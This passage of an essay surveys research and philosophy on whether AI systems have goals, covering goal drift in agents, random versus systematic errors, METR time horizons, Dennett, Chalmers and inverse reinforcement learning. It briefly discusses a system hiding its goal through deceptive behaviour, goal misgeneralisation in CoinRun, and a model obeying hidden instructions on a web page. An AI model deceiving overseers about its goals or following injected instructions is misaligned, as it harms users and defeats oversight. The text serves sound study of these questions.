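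Even a consistent ranking may not support precise numbers. If somebody would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, they should pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' judgements follow rules like this, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The models were estimating what a person would pay, not reporting their own preferences, so the result doesn't contradict the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found. But it does suggest caution about figures such as ten lives for one, which depend on how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another, not only on which it prefers.

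The most important limitation of preference studies is that a model can reliably state a preference that doesn't motivate it to act. It might consistently say that it would rather have a parrot than a toaster but do nothing to get a parrot. It could have learned a stable picture of what an assistant would say, and a better model would presumably learn a more stable picture. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses the term "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle for this kind of mismatch. Preference studies are therefore evidence that larger models give more coherent answers, but they don't show that the models want anything in the behaviourist sense, let alone that they have a drive.

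### Losing track of the assignment

An agent that works for hours has to keep pursuing its goal as its record of past events grows. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models do this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal in the instructions, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them temporarily pursue a different goal as a means to the assigned one. The runs could exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

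All the agents tended to drift further from their instructions when they had to adapt over a long period and faced pressure to do something else. This seems to be partly because they became more inclined to continue patterns as their history grew. For example, an agent instructed to protect the climate might first have to raise money for it. After it has traded profitably for long enough, its history looks like that of an agent that cares about profit, and it may keep trading for profit.

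Goal drift is evidence that an assigned goal doesn't automatically become stable. It's also mildly reassuring about hidden goals, because a model that drifts from its instructions might also drift from a secret plan. This isn't certain, because instructions are only text in the model's input, while a goal acquired in training would be in its parameters and wouldn't fade as the input got longer.

Models can also fail in less orderly ways over very long runs. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites Vending-Bench, a 2025 test where models run a simulated vending machine. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Such a model might have stopped pursuing any goal, so its failure is hard to describe as pursuit of the wrong one.

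### Systematic and random errors

Whether models fail by pursuing the wrong thing or by pursuing nothing in particular is the subject of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same problem many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

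Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 12 half the time and 16 the other half. Its average answer is 14, so its bias is 4 and its squared bias is 16. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 20, and variance makes up 20% of it. Now suppose a better model answers 10 half the time and 12 the other half. Its squared bias and variance are both 1, so its total error is 2, and variance makes up 50% of it. The better model has a higher error-incoherence, even though its answers vary less.

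Hägele and colleagues used versions of this split that suit multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each problem. The results depend on what changes:

- **Length of reasoning.** The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder problems take longer, but this was not the whole explanation. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the longer attempts had a higher random share, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.
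- **Model size and difficulty.** On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or grew with size, though this trend was noisy.
- **Deliberate extra effort.** Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their answers and slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging many answers from o4-mini reduced it much further, since the variance of an average shrinks in proportion to the number of answers.

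They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They also argue from theory that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next, and that almost no dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. This shows that optimisers won't arise by accident, but training doesn't select models at random. Almost no arrangements of letters are grammatical English either, yet trained models produce grammatical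 English easily. The argument therefore depends on how strongly developers train models to reach outcomes, and Hägele and colleagues accept that considerable effort could produce an optimiser.

Their measurements don't fully support the conclusion either, because a model can give random answers and still have a steady goal. A student who doesn't know the answer to a physics question may guess differently each time but still want to pass the exam. To test whether a model's goal is steady, one would have to check whether its varied actions tend towards the same outcome, and exam questions offer little opportunity for that.

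The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think the models' training objectives conflicted with those answers in any important way. They expect systematic errors to dominate if a developer rewards the wrong thing, since a more capable model would then learn it more accurately. CoinRun shows that a systematic error can appear even when the reward is correct, if the training levels don't distinguish the reward from something easier to pursue.

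### Has wanting grown with task length?

Soares predicted that systems would seem to want things more as they became able to do longer tasks. METR measures this ability by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two most goal-directed models in Everitt and colleagues' tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. That is at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

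This increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become hopelessly erratic on long tasks. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake during each hour's worth of human work. That chance is 50% for a model with a one-hour horizon and about 4% for one with a 16-hour horizon. Real failures aren't so regular, but the newer model must either make far fewer serious mistakes or recover from far more of them.

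This is compatible with *The Hot Mess of AI*, because the paper mainly measures what share of errors are random, not how many errors there are. As in the example with the two models, errors can become much rarer while a larger share of them are random. So models have probably become steadier at assigned tasks, even if their remaining failures on hard problems look less and less like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

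The longer horizons don't test Soares's claim. Wanting, in the behaviourist sense, has almost certainly increased, since a model that finishes a two-day project has presumably overcome more obstacles than one that finishes an hour's work. But this is true nearly by definition. Testing the claim requires a measure of wanting that doesn't just count completed tasks.

Everitt and colleagues' ratio could help separate persistence from skill, because it takes ability into account. If models with longer horizons also used a larger share of their abilities, this would be evidence that persistence had grown as well as skill. But the models they tested all date from early 2025 or before, and they had to exclude reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The frontier models in *The Hot Mess of AI* also date from 2025, and the grid experiments used one small model. The 2026 preference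 studies cover newer models, but a score for consistent preferences doesn't measure how much of its ability a model uses. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a model with a 16-hour horizon is more persistent than its predecessors or only more skilled.

Even a clear increase in effort would not show whether the model has a goal of its own, because a time horizon doesn't measure what a model carries over from one assignment to the next. Researchers could test this by giving models with different time horizons the same conflicting tasks and looking for outcomes nobody requested. The experiment with the useless keys is a modest version of this test, and the small model that pursued them usually still reached its goal.

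## Is a goal in the system or in the description of it?

One can say that the small model in the grid experiments wanted the useless keys, or that its training had made steps towards keys more likely, and both statements fit the same runs. Philosophers disagree about whether saying the model "wanted" the keys adds a fact about the system or is only a convenient way of talking. The disagreement matters for the claim that goals can be known only after the fact, because people sometimes defend that claim by saying that a goal is just an interpretation of behaviour.

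### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Daniel Dennett's account is the usual starting point. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could adopt one of three "stances":

- From the physical stance, the player uses the laws of nature to work out what the machine's electrical state will cause. This would succeed in principle but take an absurd amount of calculation.
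- From the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part does its job. The prediction fails if something breaks.
- From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate, and certain information, such as where the pieces are. The player then asks which move would be most rational. The prediction fails if something breaks or if the program plays badly.

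Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope of predicting a program's move was to work out the best move available to it. Dennett thought the choice between stances was pragmatic, and that the same person could use the intentional stance as an opponent and the physical stance as a repairman. He didn't claim that the computer really had desires, and he pointed out that the predictions are the same whether one speaks of desires or goal specifications.

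The intentional stance works only if somebody can supply the goal. In chess, the rules supply it. Dennett also imagined visitors to a distant planet whose inhabitants are nothing like humans. If natural selection shaped these creatures, the visitors can find out what the creatures need and what threatens them, estimate which goals would serve those needs, and start predicting their behavior. Similarly, one could try to infer a trained model's goals from what training rewarded. This can fail, as it did with the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin even though training had rewarded them for reaching it.

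### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs and desires exist. He began with a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars on a white background, one can instead send a short rule for drawing the bars and a list of exceptions. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found that description.

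The saving depends on how many dots break the rule. Naming each exception takes 10 bits, so a list of nine takes 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots break the rule at random, even the most efficient list takes more than 700 bits. If half the dots do, the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern left.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself, although it might need around ten trillion of them. Someone who knew only the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to calculate all of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could guess the next move in their head. They would sometimes be wrong, but they would be using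 a pattern that the first person had missed. Similarly, according to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett said that an alien that could calculate every physical cause and effect around it would miss something real if it never used the intentional stance.

People can't attribute just any goal to a system, because a bad attribution leads to bad predictions. Dennett compares bad attributions to astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns. The utility function that Shah's twitching robot maximises doesn't help with prediction either, because it is as long as the record of the twitches.

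Dennett's view isn't plain realism either, because he thought there could be no deeper fact about which of two conflicting descriptions gave a person's real beliefs. In his example, two observers, Brown and Jones, predict what a woman called Ella will do. They attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to her, but they simplify in different ways, and each treats failed predictions as noise. Both do far better than chance, and neither can improve by studying the other's successes, yet they might disagree about a matter of life and death.

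Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, argued that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids explaining how beliefs and desires relate to the physical facts. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests the stricter condition that people should talk about thoughts and wants only when this unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat would not meet this condition, presumably because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. Soares's crawling blender would meet it, because spitting out oranges, crossing a kitchen and finding a socket have little in common except that they all lead to blended apples.

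### Goals as inner causes

Realists hold that a goal explains an action because it is a state of the agent that helps to cause the action. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1960s that a person's reason for acting, a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, also causes the act. Suppose a man opens a window when he wants fresh air and also wants to annoy a colleague who hates draughts. Either desire would explain what he did, but he may have acted on only one. On Davidson's view, his real reason is the one that caused him to open the window. Later accounts add intentions, which are plans an agent has settled on and doesn't reconsider at every step. Programmers have built software agents that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately.

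Davidson nevertheless thought that people interpret one another from behaviour. He compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this understated how much interpretations can differ, since switching scales never changes a weather forecast, whereas Brown and Jones may disagree about what Ella will do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a much stronger realist, held that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett replied that an orderly pattern need not come from an equally orderly mechanism. A bird's wing, for example, follows aerodynamic principles that aren't written down anywhere in the bird.

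Realists can answer that a system may behave as if it had a goal without having one. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. Shah's tic-tac-toe table is a small version of this. If the table covered every position under every set of rules, it would always make the same move as the player that searches, but only the searching player works out what leads to a win. If goals are inner causes, the table doesn't have the goal of winning.

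A lookup table of moves is feasible for tic-tac-toe, which has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, board arrangements. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are about 10¹⁷² arrangements, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A program that plays Go well must therefore choose its moves some other way. The lookup table is a good objection to defining a goal as a pattern in behaviour, but it doesn't give us two practical systems that are equally capable and behave alike everywhere.

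Okasha discusses a more realistic case, the spider Portia, which hunts by taking detours around obstacles. It seems to scan the terrain and plan a route, even when it has to lose sight of its prey. Experimenters varied what the spider could see and showed that it steers by a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its view, so it was a mistake to attribute a plan to it.

Okasha also describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make that food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit, but if it stops, the value of the food must have been influencing its action. Dickinson also required the animal to learn the new action when the food starts to depend on a different one, and he argued that rats meet both conditions. These tests measure only behaviour, but they provide evidence about inner causes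 because they change one possible cause at a time.

### Chalmers's thought log

Researchers can also look inside an AI system. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that they try to read its "propositional attitudes", which are attitudes towards a statement, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. He argues that finding a model's active concepts is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole statement is not enough either, because a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or be trying to cause one.

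His long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system keeps a running list of the first one's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself, so the goals would appear before the action.

Chalmers takes the idea from a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how one could work out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him. Davidson's interpreter worked only from behaviour. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but engineers can know nearly everything about a neural network's parameters and activity. However, they lack an agreed theory of which of these facts amount to which attitudes.

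Most existing theories of what an internal state represents rely on two ideas. One is that a state represents whatever it reliably accompanies, as a cell in the visual pathway may represent an edge. The other is that a state represents whatever it leads the system to do or seek. Probes depend mainly on the first idea, which suits beliefs better than goals. To train a probe that detects whether a model believes there is a black piece on a certain square, researchers check the probe's answers against the board. They have nothing similar to check a goal probe against unless they already know the model's goal. Chalmers concludes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals, and he sees similar gaps in other current methods.

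The proposal doesn't depend on AI systems having minds, because Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough that even a thermostat has one. A thought log can also be useful to someone who disagrees with Fodor and thinks goals are only patterns in behaviour, because they could still use a model's internal states to predict that behaviour.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a "reference frame". They start from four conditions for being an agent, and argue that each requires the observer to make a choice:

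- An agent has a boundary. But a person using a stick could be an agent with or without the stick.
- It is the source of its own actions. Whether it passes can depend on which variables the observer includes in a model of causes and effects.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs some principle for excluding such goals.
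- It adapts. A fixed rule that links each situation to an action adapts in the sense that its actions vary, but not in the sense that the rule ever changes.

The argument for frame-dependence is persuasive, although Abel and colleagues say they haven't proved it formally. But a property that depends on a frame can still be measured objectively. A car's speed depends on a frame, for example, and a police officer can measure it relative to the road. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, yet they also suggest that one could follow Dennett and choose the frame that predicts or explains best. Rajcic and Søgaard claim that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, but to establish this they would have to rule out every such way of choosing a frame.

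Okasha asks whether biologists find goals in nature or project them onto it. He has three reasons to suspect projection. The term "goal-directed" is common in neuroscience and psychology, but biologists in general seldom use it. The processes called goal-directed also differ greatly, so learning how a salmon finds its home stream explains nothing about how a tadpole becomes a frog. And from an early age, people tend to see purposes where there are none. These processes may have little in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something.

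He thinks the best defence of real goals is that the processes share an inner state that represents the end point and helps to bring it about. This is plausibly true of some animals, but less clearly true of a developing embryo. The Sokoban agent partly meets the condition, because researchers changed its moves by altering its internal plans. The risk of projecting goals onto a system is greater with language models than with tadpoles, because a language model can write "I want" whether or not it has such a state.

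### AlphaGo with and without its search

AI safety researchers have had this dispute too. Adam Shimi at first wanted to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone, so that any two systems that behaved the same would be equally goal-directed. Richard Ngo replied that he couldn't see how two generally intelligent systems could behave identically without thinking in much the same way, unless one used an infinite look-up table. He compared relying on that exception to telling a rocket engineer that the concept of length is useless because an engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light.

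Ngo's own example was AlphaGo. The full program searches through many possible continuations of a game and picks moves that do well in them. One of its neural networks, which judges how good a position is, can also play very well without the search. Ngo thought it would be hard to tell from their play that the two work differently. But knowing that they do helps to predict their moves in positions that nobody has seen them play. If a position contains a trap that becomes visible only eight moves ahead, the full program has a good chance of finding it by searching, while the network alone will probably miss it unless it resembles something from training.

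If the two would play differently there, their behaviour does differ, but not in the games anyone has watched. Shimi's later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, relies on this distinction. He says what matters is the whole range of things a system might do, because some of them are dangerous. Knowing the system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out what that range includes, and its training data and learning algorithm are also useful evidence. He denies that this is behaviourism, since Dennett does attribute beliefs and desires to systems.

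By this point, Shimi and Ngo held similar views. Shimi treated a system's inner workings as evidence for its goals, while Ngo thought they were also part of what people mean by a goal. In practice, both views give researchers a reason to study those inner workings.

One reader asked Shimi about deception, since a system with a goal could behave in almost any way for a while. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, though he wasn't sure anyone could detect the deception. His answer defends the definition but is less comforting to people who depend on the system, because they may learn of its goal too late.

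### Whose goal is it in a language model?

With a language model, it is often unclear which thing is supposed to have the goal. Suppose a shop's online assistant runs on one. A prompt instructs the model to play Max, a cheerful adviser, and to sell extended warranties. A small program keeps calling the model until the customer buys or leaves. The model's parameters, or weights, also serve millions of people who never mention warranties. The prompt states the goal but can't act, and the program makes the assistant persist but contains nothing about warranties.

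Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that chatbots built on language models are best understood as playing characters. On this account, the desire to sell warranties belongs to the character Max, and the same weights could play a customer who refuses to buy one. This is a good reason not to treat everything a model says about its desires as a report about its weights. A character's desires can still do harm, because if Max can charge a credit card, the customer loses real money.

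The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any lasting character lies behind a chatbot's replies. Each reply is a separate computation, and ten replies may come from ten data centres, so he thinks the user only imagines a continuous companion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, answer that a character exists in the conversation and not inside any one machine. Using Dennett's test, they argue that the character is plausibly real because attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation better than any lower-level description does. By contrast, attributing desires to Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*, doesn't help anyone predict what the ball will do.

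Keeling and Street think a character can be predictable without having a mind. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, a ruthless queen and a rambling bard may act predictably, but the minds of the two people playing them explain the game more simply and reliably. The case for saying that a language model's characters have goals of their own could fail in the same way. If the model pursued one aim whichever character it played, that aim would belong to the model and might predict its behaviour better than the character's goals did.

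In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that people talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This quasi-agent is tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. The prefix "quasi" leaves open whether these beliefs and desires are real. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) calls the search for the right physical or virtual thing interesting but ultimately a dead end.

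Asking which part of a system contains a goal may not help with questions about minds, but it is useful for questions about goals because the answer shows developers what they would have to change. If the shop replaces the model behind Max, its assistant, with a competitor's and Max still pushes warranties, the goal is in the prompt and the program. If the shop instead rewrites the prompt to make Max recite poetry and he still steers customers towards warranties, the goal is probably in the weights. The small model's attraction to useless keys looks like a goal in the weights, because nobody prompted it to seek them.

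A system can also contain goals that conflict. Okasha's example is an ant infected with a liver fluke. The fluke needs to get into a sheep, so it makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. A biologist who treats the ant as a single agent that wants to survive will not understand the climbing. A language model that reads a web page with hidden instructions may similarly work for its user in most respects and for the page's author in one.

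### Does interpretation have to wait?

The intentional stance is a method of prediction. A chess player who uses it attributes the goal of winning to the computer before it moves, and will probably lose if the attribution is wrong. So even if goals are only descriptions, it doesn't follow that people can know them only afterwards. If an observer had to invent a new goal after each action, the list of goals would be as long as the list of actions, so it wouldn't count as a real pattern by Dennett's test.

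The claim that a system's goals can be known only after the fact needs the further premise that everything people can learn beforehand fits at least two sets of goals, which predict different actions in the case that matters. That evidence has to include the system's training, its internal states, and its behaviour in both tests and normal use.

Dennett's story about Ella does not supply this premise. Brown and Jones interpret her equally well but disagree about something crucial, yet Dennett accepts that someone who studied her in enough detail might have predicted what she would do. That person would have had to use the design or physical stance instead of relying on her beliefs and desires, but could still have made the prediction before she acted.

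Ella's action wouldn't settle the dispute either. The observer who predicted wrongly could count it as noise, as the other observer did with earlier failures, and could still have the better record overall. If there is no fact about which interpretation is right, we can't discover one in hindsight. The idea that action finally reveals a system's goal therefore fits better with realism, which holds that the goal was there all along. But a realist who thinks goals are inner causes has no reason to assume that only action can reveal them.

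## Why does behaviour fail to settle which goal a system has?

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect about a system's goals, but it can fit several incompatible goals equally well, a problem known as underdetermination. On CoinRun's training levels, an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have made much the same moves as one whose goal was to go right, so watching an agent play a million more of those levels would not have shown which goal it had.

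Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. They start with behaviour and look for the reward function behind it, rather than using rewards to train behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Other ambiguity disappears when the situation changes, as it did when researchers moved the coin. According to Arghal and colleagues, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. This works only if the agent pursues its goal perfectly and keeps the same goal in each new environment. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions.

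### One diner, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They divided an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose a diner always takes salad when offered salad or cake. At least three pairs fit:

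- The diner likes salad. R gives 1 to salad and 0 to cake, and the planner picks the option with the highest reward.
- The diner likes cake but always chooses badly. R gives −1 to salad and 0 to cake, and the planner picks the option with the lowest reward.
- The diner doesn't care. R gives 0 to both, and the planner ignores rewards and follows the rule "take the salad".

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that pairs of all three types exist for every policy. Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the rewards. More observation doesn't help, since the proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

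The explanations matter to anyone who wants to give the diner the dish they like. Suppose the preferred dish is worth 1 to the diner and the other is worth −1. A waiter who brings the wrong dish leaves the diner 2 worse off than the right dish would have. A waiter who tosses a coin leaves the diner 1 worse off on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

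The result is less worrying for someone who only wants to predict what an AI system will do, because anyone who knows the system's whole policy can do that whichever explanation is right. The explanations lead to different predictions only if the planner or the rewards change. For example, if a developer corrects the system's planning and leaves its rewards alone, a system whose goal was salad will still take salad, but one whose goal was cake will switch to cake. A new version of a model could therefore behave very differently even though its goal had stayed the same.

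### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They argued that simplicity doesn't identify the right pair, for two reasons:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can work out the policy by applying the planner to the rewards. This takes only a short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
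2. Anyone who has the policy can construct all three types of explanation with a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else". These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, we can reverse the rewards and make the planner aim for the opposite of what it is given. The new pair fits equally well and takes only slightly longer to describe.

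One might briefly describe the policy of a chess program such as Deep Blue as "search for moves that lead to won positions". One could call the won positions its goal and the search its planner, or call the whole description a rule that the machine follows without preferring anything. The program has the same length under either set of labels. The theorem therefore shows that Deep Blue's engineers needed some reason other than simplicity for dividing the program into a goal and a planner, though they may still have been right to say that it aimed to win.

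Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these artificial ones, because it has to describe human irrationality in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of their argument has to assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent a language that expresses the correct pair in a single character.

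Yet people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which they can't learn from behaviour alone. For instance, if we assume that the diner is rational, we can infer that they like salad. Many researchers make the weaker assumption that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. This works for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. For example, it implies that someone who forgets their umbrella every time it rains likes getting wet.

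Engineers can sometimes get the missing assumption from an AI system's design. If they read a game-playing program and see that it picks the move with the highest score, they can rule out the possibility that it is trying to lose and failing, but they learn this from the code rather than from watching it play.

### Agent or device?

One can also ask whether a system's behaviour calls for a goal at all. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea of choosing a stance into a comparison of two hypotheses. A device reacts to its inputs according to some direct rule, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. If each hypothesis has a probability of one half at the start, Bayes's rule gives

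P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability that an agent would have behaved as the system did, averaged over the goals it might have. M_d is the same probability for a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

One experiment compared two hypotheses about a yellow triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The first was that the triangle was an agent, which had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took one of the best steps towards it. The second was that it was a device, which chose each step from its last move and what was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times more probable for an agent than for a device. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because that balloon was hard to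 reach. When it ran in circles or simply turned at each wall, it counted as a device. Neither hypothesis explained random movement well, but the test favoured the device, with a probability of 92%.

Whether the test classes a system as an agent or a device depends on what each hypothesis allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. If agents had to keep the same goal for the whole run, the device hypothesis fitted better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis fitted much better, although the triangle's moves were the same. The test also couldn't detect a goal that wasn't on the list, so a triangle whose goal was to stay close to the walls would probably have been classed as a device.

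A longer list of devices causes a different problem. If a device can be any computer program, one possible device works out what an agent with a certain goal would do and then does it, so it fits that agent's behaviour perfectly. The only penalty for calling the agent a device is then the program's extra length, which stays the same however much evidence comes in. Orseau and colleagues suggest also taking computing time into account, which makes such programs less probable.

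### How much does the mouse want the cheese?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett, but they measured how well a particular goal predicts behaviour. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with n options, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)].

Here D is the system's decision, S is the situation it can see, and E is the average over what the system actually does. π_β is the expected behaviour of a system that pursues a given utility function with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a system chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), so it chooses at random when β is 0 and chooses the best option more reliably as β increases. The term log(1/n) is the score for predicting the decision by guesswork.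 MEG is therefore the improvement over guesswork from assuming the goal, using whichever β predicts best. For a series of decisions, one adds up the improvements.

In their example, a mouse sits in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction is also 90%, which requires a β of about 1.10. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. Giving each direction a 50% chance scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. MEG is the difference, 0.368.

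| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the values for 80% and 100%, and the other two follow from the same definition. MEG can also be read as the average evidence from each run. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in nine runs out of ten, this result is about 40 times more probable for a mouse that seeks cheese 90% of the time than for one that moves at random.

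A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score shows that the cheese affects the mouse's movements, but not whether the mouse likes it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. But a negative score wouldn't tell us whether the mouse is sensible and hates cheese or perverse and loves it, which is the same problem as with the diner.

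The researcher has to specify in advance which events count as decisions, which outcomes the system might care about, and which utility function to test. They must also be able to try other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

If the utility function is unknown, the method tries every function in a chosen set and keeps the highest score. The mouse effectively has only three options, which are to prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. For harder problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, but training may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound. The set must also exclude functions that reward the system's own actions directly. Otherwise every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, like that of Shah's twitching robot, gets the maximum score.

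Searching for the utility function that best fits a system's behaviour can easily find the wrong goal, as an experiment in a small grid world shows. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for reaching a goal region of one to four squares while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew, the score for the true reward function fell, because a larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted it better than the reward function they had used to create it.

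Means and ends are just as hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can influence next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will appear at least as directed towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. This result is more useful for detecting goal-directedness early than for identifying the system's final goal.

### The case against any objective measure

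Rajcic and Søgaard collected problem cases for measures like MEG. In the simplest, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so its search looks like aimless wandering. MEG is 0 in this case, but they point out that it would be 0 whatever the mouse did, so a score of 0 doesn't rule out that the mouse is looking for cheese. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues would agree, since they describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides.

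In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Even moving at random always gets it there. Its behaviour again doesn't show whether it wants to be there, because the environment gives it no effective choice. An experimenter could find out by giving it a way to escape.

The details of a goal are harder to determine from behaviour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese now or be willing to save it for later. One can add a further condition to any description of its goal and ask whether the mouse wants that too. Experimenters could test any one condition, for example by offering cheddar and mozzarella, but never all of them.

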